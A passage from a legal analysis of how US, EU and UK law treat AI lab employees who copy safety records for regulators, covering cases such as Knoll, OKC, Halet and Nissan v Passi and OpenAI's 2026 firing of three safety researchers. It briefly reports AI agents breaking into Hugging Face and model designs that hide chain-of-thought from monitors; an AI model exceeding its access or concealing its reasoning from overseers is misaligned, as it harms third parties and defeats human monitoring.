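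In *Knoll Associates Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (Schnackenberg, 1968), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Knoll. It held that Prosser had stolen the documents to help the FTC in a pending case, and that by using them the FTC "knowingly gave its approval" to the theft and violated the Fourth Amendment. The court set aside the FTC's order on pricing and told it to reconsider the case without any of Prosser's evidence. One judge thought there was substantial independent evidence for the main charge, but he agreed that the FTC should redo its analysis.

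*Knoll* makes more sense if the decision depends on the pending case and the contact between Prosser and the FTC's lawyers, and later courts have mostly read it that way. If knowing use of stolen documents were always enough to exclude them, *Knoll* would contradict *Burdeau*, which the main text of the *Knoll* opinion doesn't mention.

### A leaked legal report at the SEC

The dispute between the oil company OKC and the SEC is closer to an AI lab employee's situation, because the leaked document was an internal investigation report. In 1977 some OKC directors accused the chief executive of misusing company funds, and the board's committee hired a Dallas law firm to help investigate. The firm sent every director a report marked "Privileged and Confidential Not for Distribution". One director gave his copy to an employee, who let it circulate. Copies reached the Department of Energy and the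 SEC, and the SEC opened an investigation in March 1978.

OKC sued to stop the SEC's investigation and claimed $15 million in damages. In *OKC Corp. v. Williams* (November 1978), Judge Higginbotham temporarily barred the SEC from using the report while the parties established how the agency had got it. He held that the SEC would have violated the Fourth Amendment if any of its officials knew, or should have known, about the informant's actions while the informant was obtaining the report. OKC relied on *Knoll* to argue that the agency's approval afterwards was enough for a violation. The judge rejected this argument and noted that the Seventh Circuit had never made clear whether Prosser telephoned the FTC before or after he took the documents. He added that the same court had since limited *Knoll* significantly in *United States v. Billingsley* (1971) and *United States v. Marzano* (1976).

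The judge also protected the informants by barring OKC from asking who they were. Instead, the SEC's lawyers had to question them in the judge's chambers, and the court would keep the testimony sealed. An AI lab employee would be much safer under this arrangement than under the disclosure order in *Unum*.

Higginbotham's *Order Granting, Partial Summary Judgment*, issued in February 1979, ended this part of the case in the SEC's favour. OKC had questioned nearly every official connected with the facts and found no evidence that the SEC had known of the taking or encouraged it. The judge also reasoned at first that nobody had "taken" the report, because the director had chosen to share it and had accepted the risk that a colleague would pass it on. Within weeks the judge withdrew that reasoning because it might "sweep too broadly". It would have helped regulators a great deal, since it would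 have covered many documents that a company entrusts to its staff.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the result in *OKC Corporation v. Harold M. Williams* (Godbold, 1980), but only because the SEC had played no part in taking the records. It left open whether one federal agency may use a document that another obtained illegally. That question would arise if, for example, an official at one agency persuaded an employee to copy a log and then shared it with a second agency that had not known about the copying.

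The SEC won, but the lawsuit stopped its investigation for more than six months. An AI lab could try to delay a state investigation in the same way. The Attorney General's best protection is a clear record of who contacted whom first and what the employee already had.

### Receiving documents and asking for more

Federal courts in California decide whether a private person acted as the government's agent by asking whether officials knew of the search and acquiesced in it, and whether the person meant to help law enforcement or had other purposes. The Ninth Circuit applied this test in United States v. Walther (1981) to an airline employee who opened a suspicious case in the hope of a reward from drug agents, who had paid him for earlier tips. The court treated him as the government's agent, although nobody had told him to open it.

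An engineer who copies a log to warn the state plainly intends to help the authorities, so her status would depend on what officials knew and did. An official's safest course is to find out what records exist and then demand them from the company. The table applies the *OKC* and *Walther* tests to some steps an official might take after the engineer's first email.

| What the official does | Likely effect |
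|---|---|
| Reads what she sent unprompted | The state had no part in the copying |
| Asks what other records exist and what the company calls them | Safe, because she can answer from memory |
| Asks for other copies she already has | Probably safe, unless she has to go back into the company's systems |
| Learns that she plans to copy more and raises no objection | Risky, because the official knows about the copying in advance |
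| Asks her to copy next month's logs | She probably acts as the state's agent |

Even the situation in the last row doesn't always violate the Constitution. A person with real authority over a document can consent to an official's seeing it, and under Judge Higginbotham's withdrawn reasoning, the SEC could have requested the report. He distinguished someone who has a document for her own work from a file clerk who looks after it. An engineer who wrote an incident log is closer to the first. But her employer would argue that she had authority to use the log, not to share it, so a subpoena is safer for the official when one is available.

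A lab might also argue that SB 53 makes every covered employee an agent of the state. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railways could count as government searches, even where the rules permitted the tests without requiring them, because the government had removed the legal barriers to them and wanted the results. SB 53 similarly removes contractual barriers to reports that the state wants to receive. But the comparison is weak because the railway rules authorised the intrusion itself, while SB 53 protects disclosure and doesn't mention searching or copying.

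If a court found that the employee acted as the state's agent, it would have to decide whether to exclude the evidence. Exclusion is the usual remedy in a criminal trial, but SB 53 provides for civil penalties. In a civil tax case, United States v. Janis (1976), the Supreme Court let the federal government use evidence that state police had seized illegally. Judge Higginbotham thought that decision might not protect the SEC, because OKC accused the SEC's own officials of the violation. His argument has been weaker since INS v. Lopez-Mendoza (1984), in which the Court refused to exclude evidence from civil deportation hearings even though the immigration agency's own officers had made the arrests. A lab would therefore have some difficulty getting the log excluded from a civil case even if an official had asked for it.

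### Asking the government to give the records back

*Burdeau* held only that the Constitution didn't require the government to return the papers. The justices did not question a court's power to control what happened to the papers, and a company can still ask a judge to use that power.

In federal cases it would use Rule 41(g) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which allows a motion for return of property by anyone harmed by an unlawful search or "by the deprivation of property". If prosecutors have not yet brought charges, judges treat the motion as a civil request and grant it sparingly. In Ramsden v. United States (1993), the Ninth Circuit listed four considerations:

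1. whether officials showed callous disregard for the owner's constitutional rights;
2. whether the owner has an interest in the property and needs it back;
3. whether the owner would suffer irreparable harm without it;
4. whether the owner has another adequate legal remedy.

A lab would struggle with the first two if an employee volunteered a copy of a log, because the officials did nothing wrong and the lab still has the original. It could argue irreparable harm if the files contained valuable secrets, but a judge could deal with that by restricting who may see them. The rule lets a court attach conditions that preserve the government's access to returned property, so prosecutors may keep a copy even if the lab wins.

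Companies and other owners are more likely to get records back when the government has overreached. In United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing (2010), federal agents had a warrant for the drug test records of ten baseball players but took data on hundreds. The Ninth Circuit upheld orders to return the other players' data. An agency that searched a large folder from an employee for unrelated wrongdoing might face a similar complaint, though the complaint might be weaker because the agency did not seize the folder.

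Rule 41(g) doesn't apply to California's Attorney General in state court. California has its own procedures for returning property, but they are mainly for items that police have seized, so a lab would have to persuade a judge to extend them to a copy that someone volunteered.

### Privileged documents in an agency's hands

Government lawyers often use a filter team to deal with privileged documents. Staff who don't work on the investigation read the files first, remove anything that looks privileged and pass on the rest. The main weakness of this method is that the team works for the agency that wants the evidence. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit stopped a filter team of prosecutors and agents from reviewing a Baltimore law firm's files and required a judge to do the review. A court can also appoint an independent lawyer, or let the company that holds the privilege inspect the documents first.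 This last option protects the company best, but it shows the company what the agency has and may reveal who sent it.

An agency may be able to follow leads from a privileged document even if it can't use the document itself. In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. OKC Corp* (Higginbotham, 1979), OKC objected that the SEC was using the leaked report to work out which ordinary business records to demand. The judge enforced the SEC's subpoena, although OKC estimated that complying would cost $100,000. He reasoned that privilege protects a client from being forced to disclose legal advice, and that the SEC was asking for records that were never privileged. He also saw little official misconduct for a court to deter when an agency innocently receives a document from someone who rightfully has it.

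The judge did not decide whether the report was privileged. OKC argued on appeal that privilege barred any use of the report, but the Fifth Circuit said in its second *OKC Corporation v. Harold M. Williams* decision (1980) that the issue wasn't before it. The judge's ruling is therefore useful to a regulator but far from settled law.

California's Attorney General has another reason to be careful with privileged records. Under State Compensation Insurance Fund v. WPS (1999), a California lawyer who receives an obviously privileged document by mistake must stop reading once the privilege is clear and notify the other side. Clark v. Superior Court applied the same duty to documents that an employee had taken. If the state's lawyers studied a lab's legal memo without notifying the lab, the lab could ask a court to disqualify them.

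The duty to notify may expose the employee. The state's lawyers need not name her, but if only five people received the memo, the company will have a short list of suspects. This is another reason for an employee to leave privileged documents out of her report.

### Can the public obtain the records?

Members of the public usually cannot obtain the records from the Attorney General. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from disclosure, and California's Public Records Act has a more general exemption for complaints to the Attorney General and the office's investigations (Government Code section 7923.600). The general exemption matters for employees SB 53 does not cover. The California Supreme Court held in Williams v. Superior Court (1993) that the exemption for investigation files does not end when the investigation does.

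The company itself may request the records to find out who reported it. OKC tried this with the SEC under the federal Freedom of Information Act. In *OKC Corp. v. Williams* (Higginbotham, 1980), the judge let the SEC withhold 13 of the 14 categories of records OKC requested, because early release could reveal the agency's strategy and help a company contact and harass witnesses. He also mentioned testimony that OKC might have retaliated against employees who cooperated with the SEC. Unlike the California exemption, the federal one he applied depends on interference with enforcement, so it weakens once a case is over.

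These exemptions mostly allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. If the Attorney General decided to release a file, a lab could sue to stop the release, as a California appeal court confirmed in Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District (2012), but it would have to show that some other law made the file confidential. The state might also have to pay compensation if it published a trade secret, because the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984).

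Records are more likely to become public if the Attorney General sues the lab and attaches them to court papers. The lab would then have to ask the judge to seal them.

### What the Attorney General could do with the engineer's email

The engineer in the running example sent her email without prompting, so the state may use the twelve-page incident log under *Burdeau*. The Attorney General could keep it, question her about it and use it to demand the company's own copy. That copy would still be useful, because the company could hardly dispute the authenticity of a document it had produced itself. Comparing the two copies would also show whether anyone had changed the log since she copied it. If the log reveals a breach of SB 53, the state could use it in a lawsuit for civil penalties and ask the judge to seal any trade secrets.

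The regulator needs to be more careful with the folder, because she probably hasn't opened most of its 4,000 files. Officials may generally look at what a private person has already examined, but they may need a warrant to go further. In Walter v. United States (1980), employees of a private company opened boxes of films that had reached them by mistake, and the FBI then watched the films without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the FBI had carried out an unlawful search.

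Courts disagree about how this applies to digital files. Google's software flagged images in a man's email as child sexual abuse material, and an investigator opened them although no Google employee had done so. A California appeal court found no violation in People v. Wilson (2020), but the Ninth Circuit found one in United States v. Wilson (2021) after reviewing the same search. Neither decision concerned a company's files, and the state could argue that the engineer had authority to show it anything she could open. It would be safer for the state to ask her which files support her report, look only at those, and get a warrant or subpoena the company for anything else. The state has no obvious use for the model designs, so it should lock them away or offer to return them.

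The Attorney General can use the memo less than any of the other items, because the state's lawyers have a duty to stop reading it and notify the company. The office can still investigate the events the memo describes by interviewing the people involved and demanding the underlying test results. If the office has already read the memo, *SEC v. OKC* supports using that knowledge to decide what to request, but a California judge might think the state's lawyers should have stopped reading sooner.

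## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom treat the same act?

European Union law protects, within limits, both an employee's report and her copying of safety records. The United Kingdom protects reports of danger more widely than California does, but its courts let employers take action over the copying separately from the report. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London and Dublin, so these laws already apply to many people who work on advanced models.

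### Who can report under the EU Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblowing Directive, set minimum standards that each member state had to write into national law by December 2021. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants, former staff and suppliers' staff. The directive would cover many of the outside evaluators whom SB 53 leaves out.

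The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. An employee may also report conduct that obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its "object or purpose". This can help her if a lab has technically followed its duties but left a danger in place, though she must still connect the conduct to an EU rule. She must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and within the Directive's scope. If the breach hasn't happened yet, it must be "very likely".

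In the European Union, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within about three months. An employee can skip this channel and go straight to an authority that the member state has designated. The authority must normally respond within three months, or six in a complicated case.

Under the Directive, she can go public if she has reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as "a risk of irreversible damage". She can also do so if she reasonably fears that the authority would expose her to retaliation, or is unlikely to deal with the breach because someone may destroy the evidence. Neither of the California statutes lets her go to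 the press. But Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive for AI company insiders, warn that member states have implemented the public disclosure option differently, often as a last resort.

If the company punishes the employee, the Directive requires her to prove only that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume retaliation, and the company has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". In California, by contrast, she must first show that her report contributed to the punishment. No contract can waive her rights under the Directive or force her into private arbitration over them.

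### Copying under Article 21

Article 21 of the Directive addresses whether an employee is liable for obtaining and disclosing information, a question American whistleblower statutes mostly leave open. Under paragraph 2, an employee who makes a qualifying report violates no duty of confidentiality and incurs no liability "of any kind" for the disclosure, provided she has reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal the breach. Paragraph 3 removes her liability for acquiring or accessing the information, unless she committed a "self-standing criminal offence" in doing so.

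Under Recital 92 of *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, an employee may, for example, copy documents she can lawfully open or take them off the premises, even if her contract makes them the company's property. She also keeps her immunity if she reads a co-worker's emails or opens files she doesn't normally use in her work. American judges have held similar behaviour against employees, including O'Day, who searched his supervisor's desk. The recital leaves the crimes of hacking and physical trespass subject to national law.

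The Directive also treats a qualifying disclosure of trade secrets as lawful. If the lab sues over trade secrets, copyright, data protection or breach of secrecy, the employee can rely on her report to ask the court to dismiss the case. The American federal immunity covers only trade secret law. Recital 97 of the Directive puts the burden on the lab to prove that she doesn't meet the Directive's conditions. The authority that receives her documents may use them as evidence but must not use or disclose the trade secrets in them beyond what proper follow-up requires.

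The main limit is that Recital 91 does not extend protection to "superfluous information" that an employee had no reasonable grounds to think necessary to disclose. An employee who sends a whole folder because one file in it matters is therefore protected for that file but probably not for the rest.

What counts as a self-standing offence is less clear, because the Directive doesn't define the term. Some national laws can treat plain copying as theft, and if every such law counted, a member state could remove most of the immunity by making it a crime. The better reading is that "self-standing" requires some further wrong, such as breaking into an account, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, doesn't appear to have decided the point. Prosecutors could charge an employee who hacked into a system, but the lab would struggle to sue her for telling the regulator what she found, because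 recital 92 preserves her defence to such lawsuits.

### Breaches of the AI Act since August 2026

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the act. It took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, although the date had been in some doubt because the EU was postponing other parts of the act that summer. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but didn't amend Article 87.

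On the same day, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The office can therefore act on an employee's report that her lab has skipped this work. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that one of these models has inadequate cybersecurity, a violation of Article 55 of the act.

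Her protection still depends on national law, because a directive doesn't by itself bind a private employer. A national statute may list the EU laws it covers and omit the AI Act, and Koivula and Koch expected some member states to update theirs late. She could reply that the AI Act is a regulation, which applies without national legislation, and that national courts must interpret their own law to fit EU law where they can. She has a good argument, but she would have to win it in court after losing her job.

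Models that a lab uses only internally are a bigger problem. Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether a risk that arises solely from internal deployment would qualify for protection. An employee could point to the act's preamble, which states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But the act might still not cover a log about an unreleased model that has been writing the company's code.

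The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone professionally connected to a provider that the office supervises can submit a report with supporting documents, anonymously and in any official EU language. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the whistleblower's identity. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

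Article 6(4) of the Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as people who report to national authorities. Koivula and Koch expected reports to national authorities to carry the strongest protection, which looks too cautious, at least on the Directive's wording.

An engineer in San Francisco could probably use the tool too, but it would be risky. Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive covers her only if EU law governs her working relationship, which a California contract normally rules out. American trade secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials either. She would usually be safer sending the log to California's Attorney General.

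### Halet v. Luxembourg

The Directive offers little protection to an employee whose employer has broken no rules. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights may help her, because it protects freedom of expression and can cover disclosures about lawful conduct. The Convention binds the UK and every EU member state.

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. After a television programme used documents from another PwC employee to expose the tax arrangements of multinational companies, Halet gave the programme's journalist 16 more. The European Court of Human Rights' *Violation of a whistle-blower's freedom of expression* (2023) describes them as 14 tax returns and two covering letters. PwC dismissed him. The Luxembourg courts fined him €1,000 and, according to the law firm De Bandt, ordered him to pay PwC one euro for moral damage. The courts accepted that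 the documents were genuine but thought they added too little to the public debate to justify the harm to PwC.

A chamber of the human rights court ruled against him in 2021. The court's Grand Chamber reversed that ruling by twelve votes to five in the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). It weighed six factors, with no fixed order of importance:

1. whether he had another effective way to report;
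2. whether the information was authentic;
3. whether he acted in good faith;
4. the public interest in the information;
5. the harm that the disclosure caused;
6. the severity of the penalty.

The first three criteria favoured Halet. PwC's tax work was legal and part of its normal business, so complaining to his managers would have achieved nothing. On the fourth, the judges held that the public interest can extend beyond illegal acts to conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, and to matters of serious public controversy, where it carries less weight. They also counted more kinds of harm than the Luxembourg courts had, including harm to PwC's clients and to the public interest in preventing theft. They still found that the public interest in the documents outweighed these harms and that a criminal conviction was a disproportionate penalty.

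This reasoning applies well to a test log that shows a serious but legal danger. An engineer who sends the log to a regulator also discloses it to far fewer people than Halet did, which should reduce the harm that a court weighs against the public interest. But the Convention binds governments, so an employee dismissed by a private lab has to persuade a national court to apply it in her dispute. The six-factor test also makes the outcome hard to predict. Halet waited about ten years for a final ruling, and five of the seventeen judges dissented.

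### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The UK left the EU before the Directive's deadline and never adopted it. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added the UK's main whistleblower rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. They protect "workers", who include employees, agency staff and some contractors. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or danger to "the health or safety of any individual".

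The health and safety category is the useful one for AI safety staff because it doesn't require a breach of law, a particular job or a minimum number of casualties. An engineer who reports that a model gives terrorists effective advice on conventional explosives is probably unprotected under both California statutes, but she has a good case under this category.

The act requires that someone's safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In Kraus v Penna (2004), an appeal tribunal read "likely" elsewhere in the same list to mean more probable than not. If an engineer thinks that releasing a model carries a 5% chance of a mass poisoning, her employer could therefore argue that harm isn't likely. She should reply that the act requires likely danger rather than likely harm, and that a 5% risk of mass poisoning endangers people whether or not the poisoning happens.

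Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. A worker can report fairly easily to her employer or to a regulator on the list of "prescribed persons". For a report to a regulator, she must reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true and within that regulator's remit. The list includes the Information Commissioner and the Health and Safety Executive, but apparently not the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A disclosure to the institute would therefore have to meet the same stricter conditions as a disclosure to a newspaper. The worker must not act for personal gain, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances, and she must normally have told her employer first or have good reason to fear retaliation or the loss of evidence. The law relaxes these conditions for exceptionally serious failures, but it would make more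 sense to add the institute to the list.

A dismissal is automatically unfair if the disclosure was the main reason for it, and the law doesn't cap the compensation. A contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

Recent reform has barely changed these rules. Since April 2026, the Employment Rights Act 2025 has expressly included sexual harassment in the list of wrongdoing. It also provides for extending the deadline for tribunal claims from three months to six. Neither change deals with AI or copied documents.

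### Breaking in to prove the point

In Bolton School v Evans (2006), a technology teacher worried that pupils could reach confidential information on his school's new computer network. He broke into the network to prove it, then told the school. The school gave him a written warning, and he resigned and claimed unfair dismissal.

He won at an employment tribunal but lost on appeal. The Court of Appeal held that the law protects the disclosure of information, not what an employee does to confirm his suspicions. The school had disciplined him for the break-in, which the judges refused to treat as part of the disclosure. The appeal tribunal had compared his conduct to breaking into an employer's filing cabinet in the hope of finding evidence.

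Evans would probably have fared no better under the Directive, because it gives hacking as an example of a crime. The two systems differ more when an employee copies a file she was allowed to open. Article 21 expressly protects her, while *Bolton School* lets a British employer argue that it punished her for copying the file, not for making the report.

That argument has limits. The Court of Appeal told tribunals to look carefully at employers who claim to have punished something related to a disclosure rather than the disclosure itself. An engineer who attaches a log to her email can also argue that sending the log was part of the disclosure, which makes it hard to separate her conduct from the disclosure. But employers do win on this ground. In Kong v Gulf International Bank (2022), the Court of Appeal accepted that a bank had dismissed an auditor for the way she criticised a colleague,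 rather than for the concerns she had raised.

British computer crime law may also be stricter than the American federal act after *Van Buren*. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee who opened customer accounts outside her assigned work, the House of Lords held that authority to view some data doesn't extend to other data of the same kind. An engineer who looks through folders unrelated to her job could also be accused of unauthorized access.

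### Nissan v Passi

Nissan dismissed Ravinder Passi, its global general counsel, in November 2020. He brought two employment tribunal claims, which included allegations of whistleblowing. When he disclosed his evidence, Nissan learned that he had kept hundreds of highly confidential and privileged documents, according to *Stealing a march* by Lorenzo and Hayes. Passi said he kept them to get legal advice and, according to the law firm Harper Macleod, because he didn't trust Nissan to produce them in the tribunal.

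In *Nissan Motor (GB) Ltd and Another v Passi* (2021), Judge Keyser of the High Court rejected both reasons. Passi didn't own the documents, so he had no right to possess them, and his suspicion about Nissan's future conduct didn't give him that right. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that the judge ordered him to hand the documents over, destroy all his copies and explain in a witness statement how he had used the information.

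The decision is harsher on employees than some American return orders. Judge Durkin let Rine keep the relevant files, and courts that apply the *Quinlan* factors at least consider whether the employer might destroy a document. Under Judge Keyser's ownership argument, that risk is irrelevant. The argument is also a little too simple, because a person can have a good reason to hold something she doesn't own, such as evidence of a danger to the public.

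Still, the case is a weak precedent against someone who reports to a regulator. The order was temporary, pending a full trial. Passi was a lawyer with privileged files, and Lewis Silkin's *High Court orders ex-employee to return confidential documents* (2022) notes that he admitted passing some of the information to at least one journalist. He could also seek evidence through the employment tribunal. In the Employment Tribunals' *Mr R Passi v Nissan Motor (GB) Limited and others* (2022), a judge partly granted his request for specific documents from Nissan, about five months after the return order.

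An older decision, Lion Laboratories v Evans (1985), is closer to an AI safety disclosure. Two former employees gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breathalyser the police used. The Court of Appeal lifted an order against publication because the public interest in the device's reliability outweighed the company's claim to confidentiality. This defence did not require any wrongdoing by the company. An engineer whose lab sues her for disclosing a dangerous test result could rely on the same defence, and it would be stronger if she had sent the result only to an official.

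### The engineer's email from Dublin or London

Suppose two colleagues of the engineer in the running example send the same three attachments. One works in Dublin under an Irish contract and sends them to the AI Office. The other works in London and sends them to a prescribed regulator with a relevant remit.

| | California | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-page incident log | Protection depends on a violation or on her job, and no whistleblower statute clearly covers the copying | Protects both report and copying if the log reveals a breach of EU law | Protects the report even if the danger is legal, but the company may act against the copying |
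| Folder of 4,000 files | Little protection, and a serious risk of a lawsuit | No immunity for files she had no reason to think necessary | Little protection, and a court would probably order its return |
| Lawyers' memo | Privileged, and section 1102.5 gives no protection | The Directive leaves privilege intact | Privileged, and a court would probably order its return |

If the log shows that the lab broke the AI Act, the Dublin employee is in the strongest position of the three. The lab can't fire her for copying it or successfully sue her for sending it, provided Irish law gives full effect to the Directive. If the log shows a danger that breaks no rule, she loses most of this advantage and the London employee is better off. Halet could help either of them, but that is uncertain.

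The Directive doesn't mention orders to return documents. An Irish court might decide that the employee owes no damages but must still give back her own copies, since an order to return a file isn't obviously a form of liability. She would lose less than Passi did, because the AI Office would already have the log.

If the company's own staff lawyers wrote the memo, the EU's AI Office might be able to read it, even though California's Attorney General would have to stop reading it. In Akzo Nobel v Commission (2010), the Court of Justice held that legal privilege in the Commission's competition investigations doesn't cover advice from in-house lawyers. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it could argue that the same rule applies to its own investigations. Even then, the employee who sent the memo might not be protected, because Irish law recognises privilege for in-house advice and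 the Directive leaves national rules on privilege in place.

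## What has happened to technology employees who took safety concerns outside the company?

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research, presentations and staff discussions before she left the company in May 2021. Much of the workforce could read many of these documents on an internal network. She photographed pages on her screen with her phone. The best-known document was a slide stating that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

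Lawyers at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid filed at least eight complaints for Haugen with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They argued that Facebook had misled investors because its public statements about the harm its products did contradicted its own research. Haugen had also given documents to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. Congress received redacted copies, which a group of news organisations then obtained. Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee in October.

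Facebook does not appear to have sued Haugen. One of its executives told the Senate that the company would not retaliate against her for speaking to Congress, a promise that did not mention her copying of internal documents. After her testimony, a spokeswoman said she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. The company also closed some internal discussion groups to most staff. As far as is publicly known, the SEC has brought no case based on her complaints.

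No court has ruled on what Haugen did, so her experience is weak evidence of what the law allows. Rule 21F-17 and the federal trade secret immunity gave her SEC complaints good protection, but neither covers what she gave the newspaper. She had also copied far more than her job required, which counted against employees in *Niswander* and *Cafasso*. Facebook probably had an arguable claim for breach of contract, but suing a witness whom senators from both parties had just praised would have been very unpopular. An employee whose disclosure attracts less attention can't count on public opinion to deter a lawsuit.

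The company, now called Meta, treated a later critic more harshly. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, published a critical memoir in 2025. Meta enforced an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting it, and the ban was still in force when she appeared in London that autumn, Transformer reports. She had still been able to testify to a Senate subcommittee that April.

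### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account and carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

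That summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Researchers read those written steps, called the chain of thought, to find out why a model misbehaved. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he then shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

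Korbak was in touch with outsiders for a different reason. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI let METR, the non-profit evaluator, examine the incident. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

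On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

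OpenAI has explained the firings only in general terms and has not published what information the three researchers allegedly mishandled. It first said, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it announced that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express (2026). It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Later that month it referred to a "pattern of misconduct", quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

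The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also denied being the source of the leak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds their claim that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. The two sides disagree on most of what matters:

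| | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | They violated clear policies on handling it | They never gave any to anyone outside the company |
| Contact with outsiders | Staff had no approval to use Signal, though this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt |
| Wang's dismissal | Her access to an executive's email was not itself a problem | OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening that email; she says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |
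| Safety concerns | They played no part | The stated reasons were a pretext |

Both sides agree there was a leak investigation and that some of the chats with Greenblatt were on Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reasons only orally. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express, he says he got no details of what he had supposedly said or when.

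Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. It looks bad for OpenAI that it gave no written reason and didn't explain what Wang did wrong, if it wasn't the email. But companies ordinarily investigate staff over press leaks, and OpenAI's chief scientist publicly voiced a similar worry about models that nobody can monitor. This suggests that holding that view isn't enough to get someone fired, although a chief scientist is harder to dismiss.

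The disappearing messages hurt both sides. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which may well be true. But an employee who uses them destroys the record that could have proved she shared nothing confidential, and her employer will say she was hiding something.

In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He replied that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. He has also said that a memo he sent the board about weak security contributed to his dismissal.

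### The search of the phones

Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids an employer to request an employee's personal social media, which it defines broadly enough to include text and instant messages. However, the employer may request material that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, and may use it only for that investigation or a related proceeding. OpenAI would presumably rely on this exception, since it was looking for the source of a leak.

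A search like this is dangerous for someone who has reported to a regulator. If a researcher had been messaging an official on the same phone, security staff looking for a leak to a journalist might have found those messages. The confidentiality of the Attorney General's hotline doesn't help her if the company reads the messages on her phone. She would at least have good evidence that the company knew about her report, which she would have to show to prove retaliation.

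### METR is not a regulator

Politicians quickly called the three researchers whistleblowers. The word fits poorly in law, at least on the public facts, because METR and Redwood Research are not government bodies. None of section 1102.5, SB 53 or the pending federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act lists outside evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures.

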